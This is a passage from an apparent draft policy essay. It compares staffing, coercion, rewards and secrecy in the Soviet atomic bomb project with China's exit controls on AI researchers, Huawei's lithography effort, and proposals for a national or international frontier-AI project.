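| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | 16 October 2026 | Published draft |

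The published rules concern people who break a regulation. Everything known about restrictions on people who have broken none comes from unnamed sources.

### The lithography project in Shenzhen

China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma hot enough to emit extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors, which take months to make, focus the light to etch circuits into silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered the technology. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there.

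According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The state runs the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes that employ thousands of engineers. Most of Reuters' information about the laboratory came from two people with knowledge of it, who asked not to be named. The Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to Reuters.

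The most important recruits had worked for ASML. Many were Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired, so they knew the technology and were less bound by professional ties. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Since 2019 China had offered semiconductor experts working abroad help with buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (420,000 to 700,000 dollars). Reuters found these sums in government policy documents, so they are better supported than the rest of the account, but they describe the general offer, not what any engineer in Shenzhen received.

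One veteran was surprised to find that his bonus came with an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the engineers were building or even that they were there. Officials at Sarov had mainly disguised the place and the product, but officials in Shenzhen also gave staff false identities, perhaps because ASML and Western governments could have identified the project from a list of its staff.

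Another team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart components of lithography machines and tries to put them back together. A camera at each desk records the work, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component receives a bonus. As in the Soviet prize decree of 1946, payment depends on a working result. But the Shenzhen task is much smaller, and an employee can presumably collect the bonus without waiting years for a test.

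Huawei's rules for its semiconductor staff come closest to those of a closed city. Employees at its offices, plants and research centres around the country often sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Teams with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. The company keeps teams apart, and one of Reuters' sources said the teams did not know what the others were doing. Staff can apparently go home at weekends, whereas most residents of Arzamas-16 in 1950 could not leave the fenced city to visit homes elsewhere.

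By December 2025 the prototype had produced extreme ultraviolet light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The main obstacle was obtaining optics as precise as the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to reach commercial chip production.

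The Chinese project is weak evidence that secrecy and isolation produce results, because it has gone furthest where it could hire people who had already done the work or buy parts of older ASML machines second-hand. Kurchatov's project also began by copying a foreign design, and its engineers also knew it could be built. But the Soviet Union tested its copy four years after its crash programme began, while the Chinese effort had been under way for about six years when Reuters described it.

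### Free to join, less free to leave

The ASML veterans and the staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba took their jobs voluntarily, whereas Soviet officials assigned Sakharov to the hydrogen bomb by decree and brought many German specialists east under guard. The Chinese state competes for skilled people with money and interesting work, and the new controls apply when they want to go abroad. AI researchers can also change employers, while a Soviet weapons designer could work only for the state. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes fierce competition among Chinese technology companies for experienced specialists.

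People who joined voluntarily had not always agreed to the restrictions, though. Someone who joined DeepSeek in 2024 agreed to work for a private company, and the government later began requiring approval to leave the country. The Germans at Obninsk had a similar experience when the authorities fenced in a laboratory they had been free to leave. The ASML veteran knew he was joining a sensitive project, but he evidently had not expected to be given a false name.

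Officials reportedly put individuals on the list because of their importance to the country, so a researcher who left DeepSeek for a university, or retired, might still need permission to travel. The reports do not describe how officials remove a name. Such a researcher could lose his company salary and still face the travel restriction, whereas Soviet scientists lost their housing and supplies when they left a closed city.

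Chinese AI researchers and chip engineers have much better options abroad than Soviet physicists, who could hardly leave the country. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age that American technology companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The signing bonuses China offered semiconductor experts abroad were far smaller, starting at no more than $700,000. Chinese officials cannot match the American offers for everyone, so it is unsurprising that they would try to restrict departures.

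### Who leaves and who still comes

When Bloomberg reported the first restrictions in May 2026, it said they might make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep people, and might lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials considered them important enough to restrict. Walsh thought China had done a "very good job" of attracting Chinese researchers home in recent years, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". A job in Beijing is a bigger risk for a researcher in California who might not be able to leave again.

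In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li at the Singapore research institute RSIS discussed barriers on both the American and Chinese sides. Li thought that elite researchers and founders might still have the connections to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs would move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the knowledge that people pass on by working together. China's exit approval could have almost the opposite effect on who moves, because it applies to the elite and leaves most students free to go.

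The best evidence that people are leaving because of the controls comes from the Hindustan Times article of December 2026. Several recent arrivals in Singapore mentioned the reports about restrictions on relatives when explaining why they would not return to China. "It's suffocating there," one said. Founders had become more discreet about moving. Some gave up Chinese grants and subsidies to start a company abroad and arrived with little more than an idea.

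These people also had strong commercial reasons to leave. Singapore gives them access to American investors, and the managers of one small company there believed it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. Chinese AI firms were in a price war, and shares in two leading developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had fallen by 91 and 85 per cent from their highs that year. The reporter also talked to people who had already moved, so the interviews could not show how many others had stayed. The arrivals cited press reports about the restrictions, so their statements do not confirm that officials had restricted them personally, but they do suggest that a travel rule can discourage people it does not yet cover.

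China had trouble recruiting foreign AI researchers before it introduced exit approval. According to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey. China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, while the Trump administration was making it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. Exit approval cannot have caused the imbalance, because the figure predates it, and a similar figure for 2026 would not prove that exit approval had made recruitment harder.

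Some senior AI staff still joined Chinese companies. VietTimes lists Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who joined ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in February 2025, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and joined Tencent in December 2025. Both moved before Bloomberg reported the new restrictions. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, joined Tencent in mid-2026, around when the restrictions became public or soon after. He may have accepted the job earlier, and one hire does not prove that the controls deter nobody. Pang Tianyu, who joined Tencent from a laboratory in Singapore in February 2026, left within nine months, according to Chinese media, but VietTimes does not connect his departure with travel rules.

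Seven months after the first report of exit approval, there is too little evidence to measure either predicted harm. Earlier emigration would show up mainly among students and junior engineers, who may take years to decide where to live. Officials do not publish how many trips they refuse, and a researcher who turns down a job in China because he might not be allowed to leave again has no reason to announce it.

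## What made the Soviet system produce results

China's exit controls on AI researchers are too new to judge by their results. The Soviet project ran for many years and produced working bombs, but it used fear, money, patriotism, stolen designs and enormous state resources together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The table compares seven groups who worked on the Soviet project. A person's outside option is the best life they could have had by refusing the job or leaving it.

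| Group | Recruitment | Rewards | Limits | Outside option | Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon designers at Arzamas-16 | Khariton's invitations, later graduate hiring | High pay, prizes, good housing, protection | Fence, informers, secrecy | A post at an ordinary institute, with worse living conditions | Experiment and design | A copied bomb in 1949, a better one in 1951 |
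| Landau and Sakharov | Official assignment | Prizes; for Landau, safety | Secrecy, surveillance, no foreign travel | Pure physics for Sakharov, possible arrest for Landau | Calculation and new ideas | Sound calculations from Landau, a new hydrogen bomb design from Sakharov |
| German specialists | Contracts, pressure, deportation | High pay, food parcels, a few large prizes | Guards, years of waiting to go home | Hardship in Germany or a prison camp | Uranium metal and enrichment methods | Uranium metal 6 to 12 months sooner, better enrichment equipment |
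| Prisoner scientists at Sungul | Transfer from camps | A laboratory, a house, their families | A sentence still to serve | A labour camp | Radiation research | Some useful safety research |
| Plutonium workers before 1953 | Party recruiters and security vetting | Special food | Fence, secrecy | An ordinary job, if they could get away | Dangerous chemistry and reactor work | Plutonium for the first bombs, at great cost to their health |
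| Chelyabinsk-40 residents after 1953 | Hiring, or birth in the city | Flats, goods, a sense of safety | Fence, secrecy | A poorer town | Routine plutonium production | Decades of output; most people stayed |
| Prisoners and deportees | Camps and deportation | Few on record | Guards, exile after their sentences | Another camp or place of exile | Digging, building, mining | Reactor buildings, closed cities, uranium ore |

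Most of these people had poor alternatives to this work, whether they were digging foundations or doing calculations for hydrogen bombs. Their rewards varied much more than their alternatives did, because officials gave the most to people whose work needed ideas or fine judgement and the least to people who dug.

Officials put the ablest people in the best-rewarded jobs, so the rewards may not explain why those people did the best work. Khariton, for example, would have been an outstanding physicist without a dacha. The groups also depended on each other. The designers could not test a bomb until the chemists had made plutonium, and the chemists could not make it until prisoners and soldiers had built a reactor.

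### Two years behind schedule

The project missed Kurchatov's first target date of 1947 and did not test a bomb until August 1949. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Kurchatov had probably been too optimistic.

Making the plutonium caused much of the trouble. Reed and Kramish heard the details at a reunion of project veterans in Dubna in 1996. Chemists at the Radium Institute had worked out how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and predicted that their process would purify it by a factor of a million, but the actual factor was 860. The plant's chemists had to redevelop the process with university laboratory equipment. They received the first irradiated fuel on 22 December 1948, had 8.7 grams of metal by the end of March, and had enough for a bomb by the end of June. Plutonium kept catching fire and scattering as dust, and only 40 per cent of the metal survived fabrication.

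Holloway also says that the project had to shut its first production reactor for a year. That seems too long, because the reactor started up on 10 June 1948 and the plant had enough plutonium for a bomb about a year later. The American scientist Albert Ghiorso, who found traces of the Soviet test in rainwater, calculated that the reactor had been running for about a year. A shutdown of a few months would fit these dates better.

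Uranium enrichment took even longer, and the project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway believes that if it had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another and is much simpler than the plutonium design. The enrichment plant had the same mix of police, prizes and patriotic staff as the weapons laboratory, but its problems were leaky barriers and corrosion, which threats or bonuses could not solve quickly.

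Some of the haste was arbitrary. According to Reed and Kramish, officials set deadlines for Stalin's birthday and other anniversaries, whether or not the necessary data would be ready. Veterans at Dubna compared the work to sending a platoon to take a hill without asking how heavy the losses would be.

The Soviet Union still built its bomb about as quickly as the United States. It tested its first bomb 32 months after its first chain reaction, compared with 31 months for the Americans. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books counts about four years in each country from the start of the main effort to the first test. Soviet physicists knew that a bomb would work and had a description of one, while the Americans had far more industry and no war damage at home. Nobody can quantify either advantage, so the similar times don't show whether the Soviet Union staffed its project better or worse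 than the United States did.

### Stolen designs, captured uranium and first claim on everything

The project had several large advantages unrelated to how it treated its staff. Klaus Fuchs reported the design of the American plutonium bomb and also that plutonium atoms often split on their own, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. This meant that a gun-type plutonium bomb would start to react too early and blow itself apart. Without Fuchs's warning, the Soviet designers might have spent a long time on a weapon that could not work.

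The captured uranium mattered because the Soviet Union had only about five tonnes of its own in 1945. Khariton and Kikoin found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Speakers at Dubna also put the saving at a year but gave the amount as 45 tonnes of uranium. The oxygen in the oxide explains only a small part of the difference. Even 45 tonnes would have nearly filled the reactor, which held 46 tons. But saving a year on the experimental reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year, because the chemists' problems with plutonium came afterwards.

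The state then spent whatever it took to find more uranium. More than 250 teams searched the country, and every geological survey had to look for radioactivity, whatever its original purpose. Reed and Kramish report that the searchers found 50 deposits, and that the Soviet uranium stock grew to 6,800 tonnes by 1955.

The timing of the project's growth is the best evidence that state resources mattered. From 1943 to August 1945, the Soviet Union already had a feared secret police, a patriotic population and physicists who understood chain reactions, but the bomb project employed about 1,000 people and moved slowly. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave it priority over everything else, and it grew several hundredfold in six years. Fear and patriotism were not new in 1945, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. Germany also had a police state and capable physicists, and Holloway mentions an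 estimate that about 1,000 people worked on its uranium project. When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Germany never started a crash programme.

Soviet officials could make little use of stolen information until someone competent read it. In October 1941 Soviet intelligence obtained a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, and officials in Moscow did nothing with it. The German army's advance on the city would be enough to explain this, but Beria also suspected a trick. *Fear and loathing in the Soviet nuclear cellar* (Cathcart, 1994), a review of Holloway's book, reports that a former KGB officer remembered Beria telling an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." About a year later Kurchatov read the report and told the government that good physicists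 had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the veterans at Dubna that spying had saved time but that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems. He may have been polite because those scientists were his audience, but a former intelligence officer had little reason to understate what spies had achieved. Reed and Kramish add that practical skills, such as reprocessing fuel rods and working the metal, were almost impossible to steal. The chemists' difficulties in 1949 support this. Espionage cannot explain the hydrogen bomb either, because Fuchs's information on it was misleading and Sakharov's design was original.

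### The case for fear

Everyone in the project knew that, from 1937, Stalin's police had arrested many of the country's most promising scientists and shot some of them. The project's leaders believed that their lives depended on the first test succeeding, even if the list of punishments attributed to Beria never existed.

Fear was probably most useful outside the laboratories. The project needed pumps, valves, graphite and instruments from factories that had their own plans to meet. Managers had gone on trial over a defective valve, and a factory director who knew this had a strong reason to put the project first. Threats also got people to the mines and building sites, where few would have gone willingly. According to Cathcart, the combination of pampered scientists and camp labourers helped the Soviet Union match American speed.

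The evidence is much weaker for the scientists' own work. Fear did not get the bomb built by 1947. It helped to keep Landau in the project, where he decided to do as little as he could. It also made people cautious. Beria decided to copy the American bomb first, a choice that Altshuler's son attributes to fear of Stalin. This was a sensible way to get one bomb to explode, but it delayed the laboratory's own better design.

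### The case for money and status

Kozlov makes the best argument for the role of rewards, which is that the 1946 decree set the prizes in advance and the results followed. He also sees a general shift after the war, with the state relying less on forced labour and more on incentives to develop new technology.

The announcement of prizes in 1946, three years before the 1949 test, does not by itself show that the money helped. Kurchatov, Khariton and Zeldovich were already working on the bomb before the decree. Evidence that scientists joined the project or changed their plans because of the money would be more convincing. The wider shift from coercion to rewards is also hard to see on the building sites, where the project still used a great many prisoners in the early 1950s.

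Landau also doesn't fit this explanation well. Kozlov's list of awards for the first bomb includes 100,000 roubles and a Stalin Prize for him. This large reward had not made him enthusiastic about nuclear work, and by 1952 he was trying to avoid any deep involvement in it.

Rewards probably mattered more to the thousands of engineers and technicians who were neither famous nor afraid of arrest. A good flat and well-stocked shops gave them a reason to take a post in a closed city and keep it. Brown argues that these comforts helped keep people at Chelyabinsk-40 for decades after 1953. Pay and housing therefore better explain why staff stayed than how the project got its best ideas.

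### The case for patriotism and scientific interest

Liya Sokhina had little to gain from the bomb project and much to lose. She graduated in chemistry in Voronezh in 1948 and went straight to the plutonium plant at Chelyabinsk-40. After one fire she collected plutonium oxide from the rafters with a brush and a bag, without a mask or gloves. She remembered typical doses of 100 rad (one gray) a year, about 50 times today's limit. This is several times the plant's average in the medical studies, but she worked in one of its most dangerous sections. Many of her colleagues, 80 per cent of whom were women, died in the 1950s.

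Sokhina described those years with pride at Dubna in 1996. She said that the war had ended only three years before she started, that she and her colleagues worked with famous scientists, and that "we did our duty". Neither money nor fear explains why she still felt this almost half a century later. But she was a survivor speaking at a reunion, and the colleagues who had died might have judged the work differently.

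The leading physicists also described their work as necessary for the country. According to Holloway, they felt the moral responsibility lay mainly with the Americans, who had built the bomb first and used it.

Zeldovich, Khariton and Flerov plainly became interested in nuclear research on their own. Their actions before anyone could reward or threaten them are better evidence of their motives than what they wrote afterwards. Zeldovich and Khariton did their early calculations before any bomb project existed. In April 1942, Flerov wrote to Stalin to demand nuclear research after noticing that American journals had stopped publishing papers on the subject and guessing that the work had become secret.

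But scientific interest could also lead people away from the bomb, as it did with Sakharov at first, and patriotism made Kurchatov reluctant to leave other war work in 1943. Patriotism also didn't bring volunteers to the uranium mines of Tajikistan. It made many people willing to work hard once they were in the project, but officials could not rely on it to get people to go where they were needed.

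### The economics of forced work

Fenoaltea's economic study of slavery, *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), argues that punishment suits work that mainly needs effort, while rewards suit work that mainly needs care. A guard can see whether a man is digging and punish him if he stops. But he can't see whether a chemist is paying attention, and frightening her may make her concentrate less.

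Mining shows both sides of the theory. Fenoaltea notes that in mines such as colonial Potosí in the Andes, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, slaves did the careful work of washing precious metal out of loose deposits, and many of them gained their freedom.

The Soviet project broadly fits this pattern. It used prisoners mainly for digging and building and gave its largest rewards to scientists. It also used skilled prisoners, but at Sungul it offered them houses and laboratories, so their careful work came with rewards too. Because of secrecy, officials could not offer the most obvious reward, freedom. According to Reed and Kramish, when prisoners finished their sentences at Chelyabinsk-40, the authorities gave them longer ones and sent them to Siberia so that they could not talk. A prisoner who knew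 this had no reason to work carefully in the hope of release. The policy also did not fully protect the secret, because a few former prisoners later escaped abroad and told Western intelligence what they knew.

A more recent theory deals with how threats affect pay. In the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, a worker accepts a job if

expected pay − cost of effort ≥ outside option − threatened harm.

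The cost of effort covers everything unpleasant about the work, and the threatened harm is what the employer would do to someone who refused it. An employer can therefore fill a post by paying more, making the worker's alternatives worse or threatening more harm.

Take a chemist whose manager wants her to purify plutonium. All the numbers here are invented, and they measure everything in roubles a month.

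| Situation | Outside option | Threatened harm | Cost of effort | Lowest pay she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is free to leave | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Officials stop other institutes from hiring her | 600 | 0 | 300 | 900 |
| They also threaten her if she refuses | 600 | 400 | 300 | 500 |

Barring the worker from leaving and threatening her cuts her pay from 1,300 roubles to 500. But if her wage is flat, she has no more reason to be careful at the lower wage than at the higher one.

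Suppose that working carefully takes extra effort that she values at 100 roubles and raises the chance of a pure batch from 50 to 75 per cent. She will do it only if a pure batch leaves her at least 400 roubles better off than a spoiled one, because a 25-point increase in the chance of gaining 400 roubles is worth 100 on average. The required difference is the same in all three situations. In the last one, her manager could pay her 300 roubles a month plus a bonus of 400 for each month with a pure batch, or 600 on average. If she were free to leave, he would have to pay an average of 1,400 for the same care.

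Coercion lets a manager get careful work for a smaller reward, but he still has to recognise that work to reward it or punish its absence. Invention is harder still to encourage, because he cannot set a bonus for an idea that nobody has had. The 1946 decree partly got around this by offering a prize for any fundamental discovery about the nucleus, but someone still had to judge which discoveries were fundamental.

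Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion raises effort in their model. The employer pays for success, and people who try harder succeed more often, so threats save him the most money on the workers who try hardest. He therefore asks for more effort when threats cost less. This result depends on an outcome that both sides can see, such as a ton of ore or a finished wall. The model also implies that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of workers and employers, because guards and fences cost money and only move gains from one side to the other.

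In an extension of the model, coerced workers avoid learning skills useful only to their current employer, because the employer would then coerce them more. Ardenne reasoned similarly in 1945, when he asked to enrich uranium instead of building the bomb.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky say their model applies most directly to private employers, who can threaten their own workers but do not control every other job in the country. The Soviet state could make life worse almost everywhere outside the project, so it had more power than an employer in the model. The workers in the model also care only about pay, effort and harm. Sokhina seems to have worked carefully for other reasons, so she would have needed a smaller bonus than the chemist in the example.

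### How Beria checked the physics

Beria could reward and punish almost anyone, but he could not judge a physicist's work. In December 1946 he came to see the experimental reactor start up in Moscow. A reactor running at low power looks much like one that is switched off. Holloway relates that Beria asked, "Is that it?" and wanted to know how he could be sure it was working.

Beria's other two checks had the same weakness. He reasonably suspected that someone had heated Alexandrov's warm plutonium, but he would not wait overnight to see whether it cooled, which was the only real test available. Asking Meshcheryakov to compare the 1949 explosion with the American ones was the best of the three checks, because the American bombs had certainly worked. But Meshcheryakov was also a Soviet physicist, so Beria was again relying on the people he distrusted.

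Holloway is the source for all three stories. He heard the last from Meshcheryakov in the 1990s, but people may have embellished the dialogue in the other two as they retold them. The stories are believable because Beria's problem was real and he used similar methods elsewhere, such as having rival groups work on the same task and asking Khariton whether the laboratory really needed Altshuler.

A supervisor in this position can punish failure, but he cannot tell whether it came from carelessness or bad luck. He also cannot tell whether a theorist such as Landau has run out of ideas or stopped looking for them.

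Beria could easily tell whether the bomb worked, because even a non-expert could recognize a 22-kiloton explosion. The government could therefore safely promise a million roubles for a "proven" design. But during the four years of work before the test, Beria had to take Kurchatov's and Khariton's word for nearly everything.

### What no comparison can settle

The Soviet Union never ran a nuclear project without coercion, so nobody can measure what coercion added. The Manhattan Project took about as long without labour camps, but it also had refugee scientists, an undamaged economy and no earlier bomb to copy. Comparing groups within the Soviet project doesn't isolate the effect of coercion either, because they differed in their tasks and abilities as well as their treatment. The project sped up after Hiroshima, but Stalin also gave it more money then, the war was over, and everyone now knew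 that a bomb could be built.

The period after Stalin's death offers the closest thing to a test of whether the scientists needed Beria to produce results. The new leaders had Beria shot in December 1953. The scientists at Arzamas-16 had much less to fear after that, and they developed the two-stage hydrogen bomb, which they tested in November 1955. They could evidently do original work without Beria, but they did it in a city that prisoners had built, with materials from plants that Beria had directed, and most of them had joined the project while he was in charge.

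## What a frontier AI project without volunteers could copy

Stalin's officials could move a physicist to Sarov by decree. If a government took over building the most capable AI systems today, alone or with allies, it might also find that too few good researchers wanted to join, but it would have much less power over them.

A frontier AI project without volunteers would face a narrower shortage of people than the Soviet project did. In *IV. The Project*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a national project to have a core team of a few hundred researchers. The Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, most of them miners and builders. An AI project also needs power stations and enormous data centres, but it can pay ordinary contractors to build them. It might lack equivalents of Khariton and Zeldovich, whom neither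 the camps nor the party committees could supply.

The United States had no such project by December 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October President Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which was to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the AI companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, so they were still largely regulating themselves. The armed forces get AI by contract, including agreements of 1 May 2026 with eight companies on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

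Google's Pentagon contract gives some idea of how researchers react to government work. About 600 Google employees signed a petition in April against classified military work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google signed the contract anyway, and several people at its AI laboratory, DeepMind, resigned. Those who resigned were a small minority and objected to particular military uses, so their departures can't show how many researchers would refuse to join a national project.

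### What the plans say about staff

In what was mainly a forecast, Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government, which would treat them much as it treats Boeing. By 2027 or 2028 the core team would move to a secure location, where its members would face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He appealed to their sense of duty and admitted they would miss some comforts. He did not say what would happen to a researcher who declined.

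A commission that advises Congress on China has called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how to set up and secure such a project. They include AI researchers, constitutional lawyers, special forces operators and people who had run cyber operations for governments.

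*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which China nationalises AI research, and over a year its best researchers merge into a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The government creates a development zone beside a nuclear power station, with secure homes and offices to which the researchers will eventually move. The zone recalls Arzamas-16, but the passage does not mention coercion, the researchers' pay or what happens to anyone who refuses. In the same scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the American government stops short of nationalising its AI companies and makes them more like defence contractors.

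The most direct treatment of recruitment is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress. It proposes a treaty with nine founding members, including the United States. It concedes that the best American researchers "might be reluctant to work for a government project", but argues that an international project would attract more of them and make them more willing to accept burdensome security. Foreign researchers might also hesitate to help build AGI for the United States alone. The project would contract the work out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so researchers could presumably keep their current employers and salaries.

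None of these plans includes conscription. They rely on duty, legitimacy and existing employers, and offer little guidance on what a government should do if those are not enough.

### What Stalin's officials could rely on

Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is weak for staffing in at least one respect, because AI researchers can choose among several companies and countries. California, where many of the companies have their offices, does not enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor.

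Forethought's treaty would change this without restricting any individual. Member countries would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. A researcher who resigned could still found a company or teach, but could do frontier work only in a country outside the treaty. Forethought proposes the ban to slow the race between developers and doesn't present it as a way to keep staff, but it would make researchers cheaper to keep because they would have worse alternatives.

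The Soviet project also knew that its first design would work, because the Americans had tested it. An AI project could copy a proven design only if it were behind a competitor. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese intelligence plans to steal the leading American model. Reluctant staff would probably be more useful for catching up than for leading, since careful copying requires fewer new ideas, but the project would still need competent people to understand the stolen material.

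Finally, Beria could see whether a bomb exploded. AI managers can check some kinds of work much more often. They can test every week whether a new model writes working programs or solves hard mathematics problems, while Beria had to wait four years. They might fairly soon catch a researcher who was quietly doing very little to improve a model's abilities, but they have no equally clear test of whether the model is safe.

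### Pay and prestige

High pay is easy to copy and cheap compared with everything else a project must buy. Paying 300 researchers 10 million dollars each would cost 3 billion dollars a year, or 0.3 per cent of the trillion dollars that Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade. The Soviet cash prizes were a similarly small share of the bomb project's costs. Civil service pay scales would not allow such salaries, which is a practical reason to leave researchers on company payrolls.

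But rival companies can raise their offers too, and some already pay tens of millions. The pay that attracts people also makes it easier for them to leave later, because after a few years of earning that much they can afford to stop working, which no Soviet physicist could do. The project could defer part of the money, much as the Soviet government doubled the salaries of its top prizewinners only while they worked in the field.

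Pay has less effect on people who object to the purpose of the work. Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind after three years of using AI to route electricity more efficiently, work that had nothing to do with weapons, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she left because of current military contracts, not because she feared an AI apocalypse. A large pay rise would probably not have kept her. It may well have kept colleagues with milder doubts, but people seldom tell reporters that they stayed for the money.

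Prestige depends even more on whether researchers approve of the project. Aschenbrenner told his readers that it would be the most important thing they ever did. Many Soviet scientists felt that way about the bomb soon after a devastating war. Without such a war, researchers are more likely to disagree about who is threatening whom. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that Liguori told the BBC her company's military work made her "ashamed to work at Google". The strongest part of Forethought's case on recruitment is that an international project might attract people who would not work for the Pentagon.

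The computers might be the project's best attraction. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly so that companies will want to take part. Researchers cannot do such experiments at a university. Sakharov had less scientific reason to join the bomb project, because he could pursue the physics he liked with a pencil in Moscow.

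### Isolation and exit approval

Aschenbrenner thought that life at a secure site "won't be so bad", because AI researchers in San Francisco already lived as if in a small college town. That may be true of single people in their twenties, but others would have children at school and partners with careers.

After 1953, closed cities kept their residents largely because the flats and shops were better than those outside. No fenced site could offer that advantage to someone on a Californian salary, so the project would have to pay people to put up with the isolation. Fixed terms would make it easier to accept. Lavrentyev served a fixed term at Sarov, and the American scientists at Los Alamos could expect to go home when the war ended. A researcher who did not know when the isolation would end would have to value the job much more to take it.

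China already requires exit approval from some AI staff, and democracies have a milder form of this control. Americans with security clearances generally have to report private foreign travel and get approval beforehand. If they ignore a refusal, they can lose the clearance and therefore the job, but they can still travel. They also agree to the rule in advance and can escape it by resigning. A frontier AI project could impose similar terms on everyone who joined.

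Holding people who had resigned would be much harder to justify. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most democracies have ratified, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own, but allows restrictions necessary for national security. A government could plausibly use that exception to stop an engineer carrying a stolen model, but it would struggle to defend an indefinite exit ban on hundreds of people because of what they remember.

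An exit ban would not get much research done, either, because a researcher who cannot leave the country can still quit his job. One physicist at Sarov resigned in the 1990s and opened a brewery. A ban would also discourage foreigners from coming, so a democratic project would lose some of the recruits it needed.

### Compulsory service

Democracies forbid most forced labour but make an exception for military service. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that the military draft did not violate it. Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour but exempts military service and work required in an emergency that threatens "the life or well-being of the community".

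A democracy could try to conscript AI researchers as soldiers, and there are precedents for drafting people with special skills. The US Army assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to the Manhattan Project through its Special Engineer Detachment, and in 1950 Congress passed a law to draft doctors. But the United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and Congress would have to vote to start again. Congress would probably also need to pass a special law for AI researchers, many of whom are foreigners or past the usual draft age.

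South Korea has a gentler system that lets some men with advanced scientific training work in approved research institutes instead of serving as ordinary soldiers. They choose the laboratory because the alternative is worse. A sharashka worked on the same principle, although its alternative was a labour camp. A country without a general draft would have to introduce one before it could offer researchers the same choice.

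A government can compel a company more easily than it can compel the company's employees. In early 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, according to a SoylentNews summary that draws on Fortune's reporting. The act allows the president to make companies accept government contracts for critical goods. It might force a company to supply a model, but the power to put government orders first expressly excludes employment contracts, so it could not force an engineer to stay and improve the model.

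Companies can also challenge the government in court, whereas no Soviet factory director could have sued Beria. Anthropic refused a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain threat", which would have forced companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut their ties with it. Anthropic sued, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026).

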